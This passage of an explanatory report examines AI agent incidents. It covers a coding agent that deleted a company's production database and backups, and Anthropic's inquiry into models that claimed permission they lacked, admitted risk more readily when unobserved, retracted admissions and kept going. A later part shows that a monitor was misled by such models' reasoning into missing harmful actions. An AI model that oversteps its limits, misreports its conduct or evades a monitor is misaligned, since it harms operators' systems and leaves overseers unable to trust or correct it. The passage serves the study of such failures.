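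Incident databases carry over these gaps and can add errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-written summary, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In Crane's account, the agent understood the task but chose a destructive way around an obstacle because it made a false assumption about what it would delete. Anyone counting causes from the summary would miscategorize the case.

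### Explanations after the event

The evidence that the PocketOS agent held a false belief is largely the agent's own explanation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. When Crane asked his question, the agent had presumably just read what it had done, the results and the rules that applied. A language model can write a plausible confession from that material whether or not it made the guess it describes. There is other evidence for the factual parts of the explanation, such as the deletion and the shared backups, but not for the guess.

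The models' answers changed depending on how Anthropic questioned them. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it had permission to enter the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When Mythos 5 had admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

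Smolin and Wilder tested for a belief by checking whether a single number could predict all of a model's answers about a case. A single number predicted Mythos 5's answers poorly, so there may be no definite answer to what it "really" believed. Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns this activity into text. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's text indicated a real system. But the tool can produce false details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

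In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that conclusion in September. It now attributes the harm to biased reasoning and recklessness, and writes that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

The same reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning. The repeated references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences.
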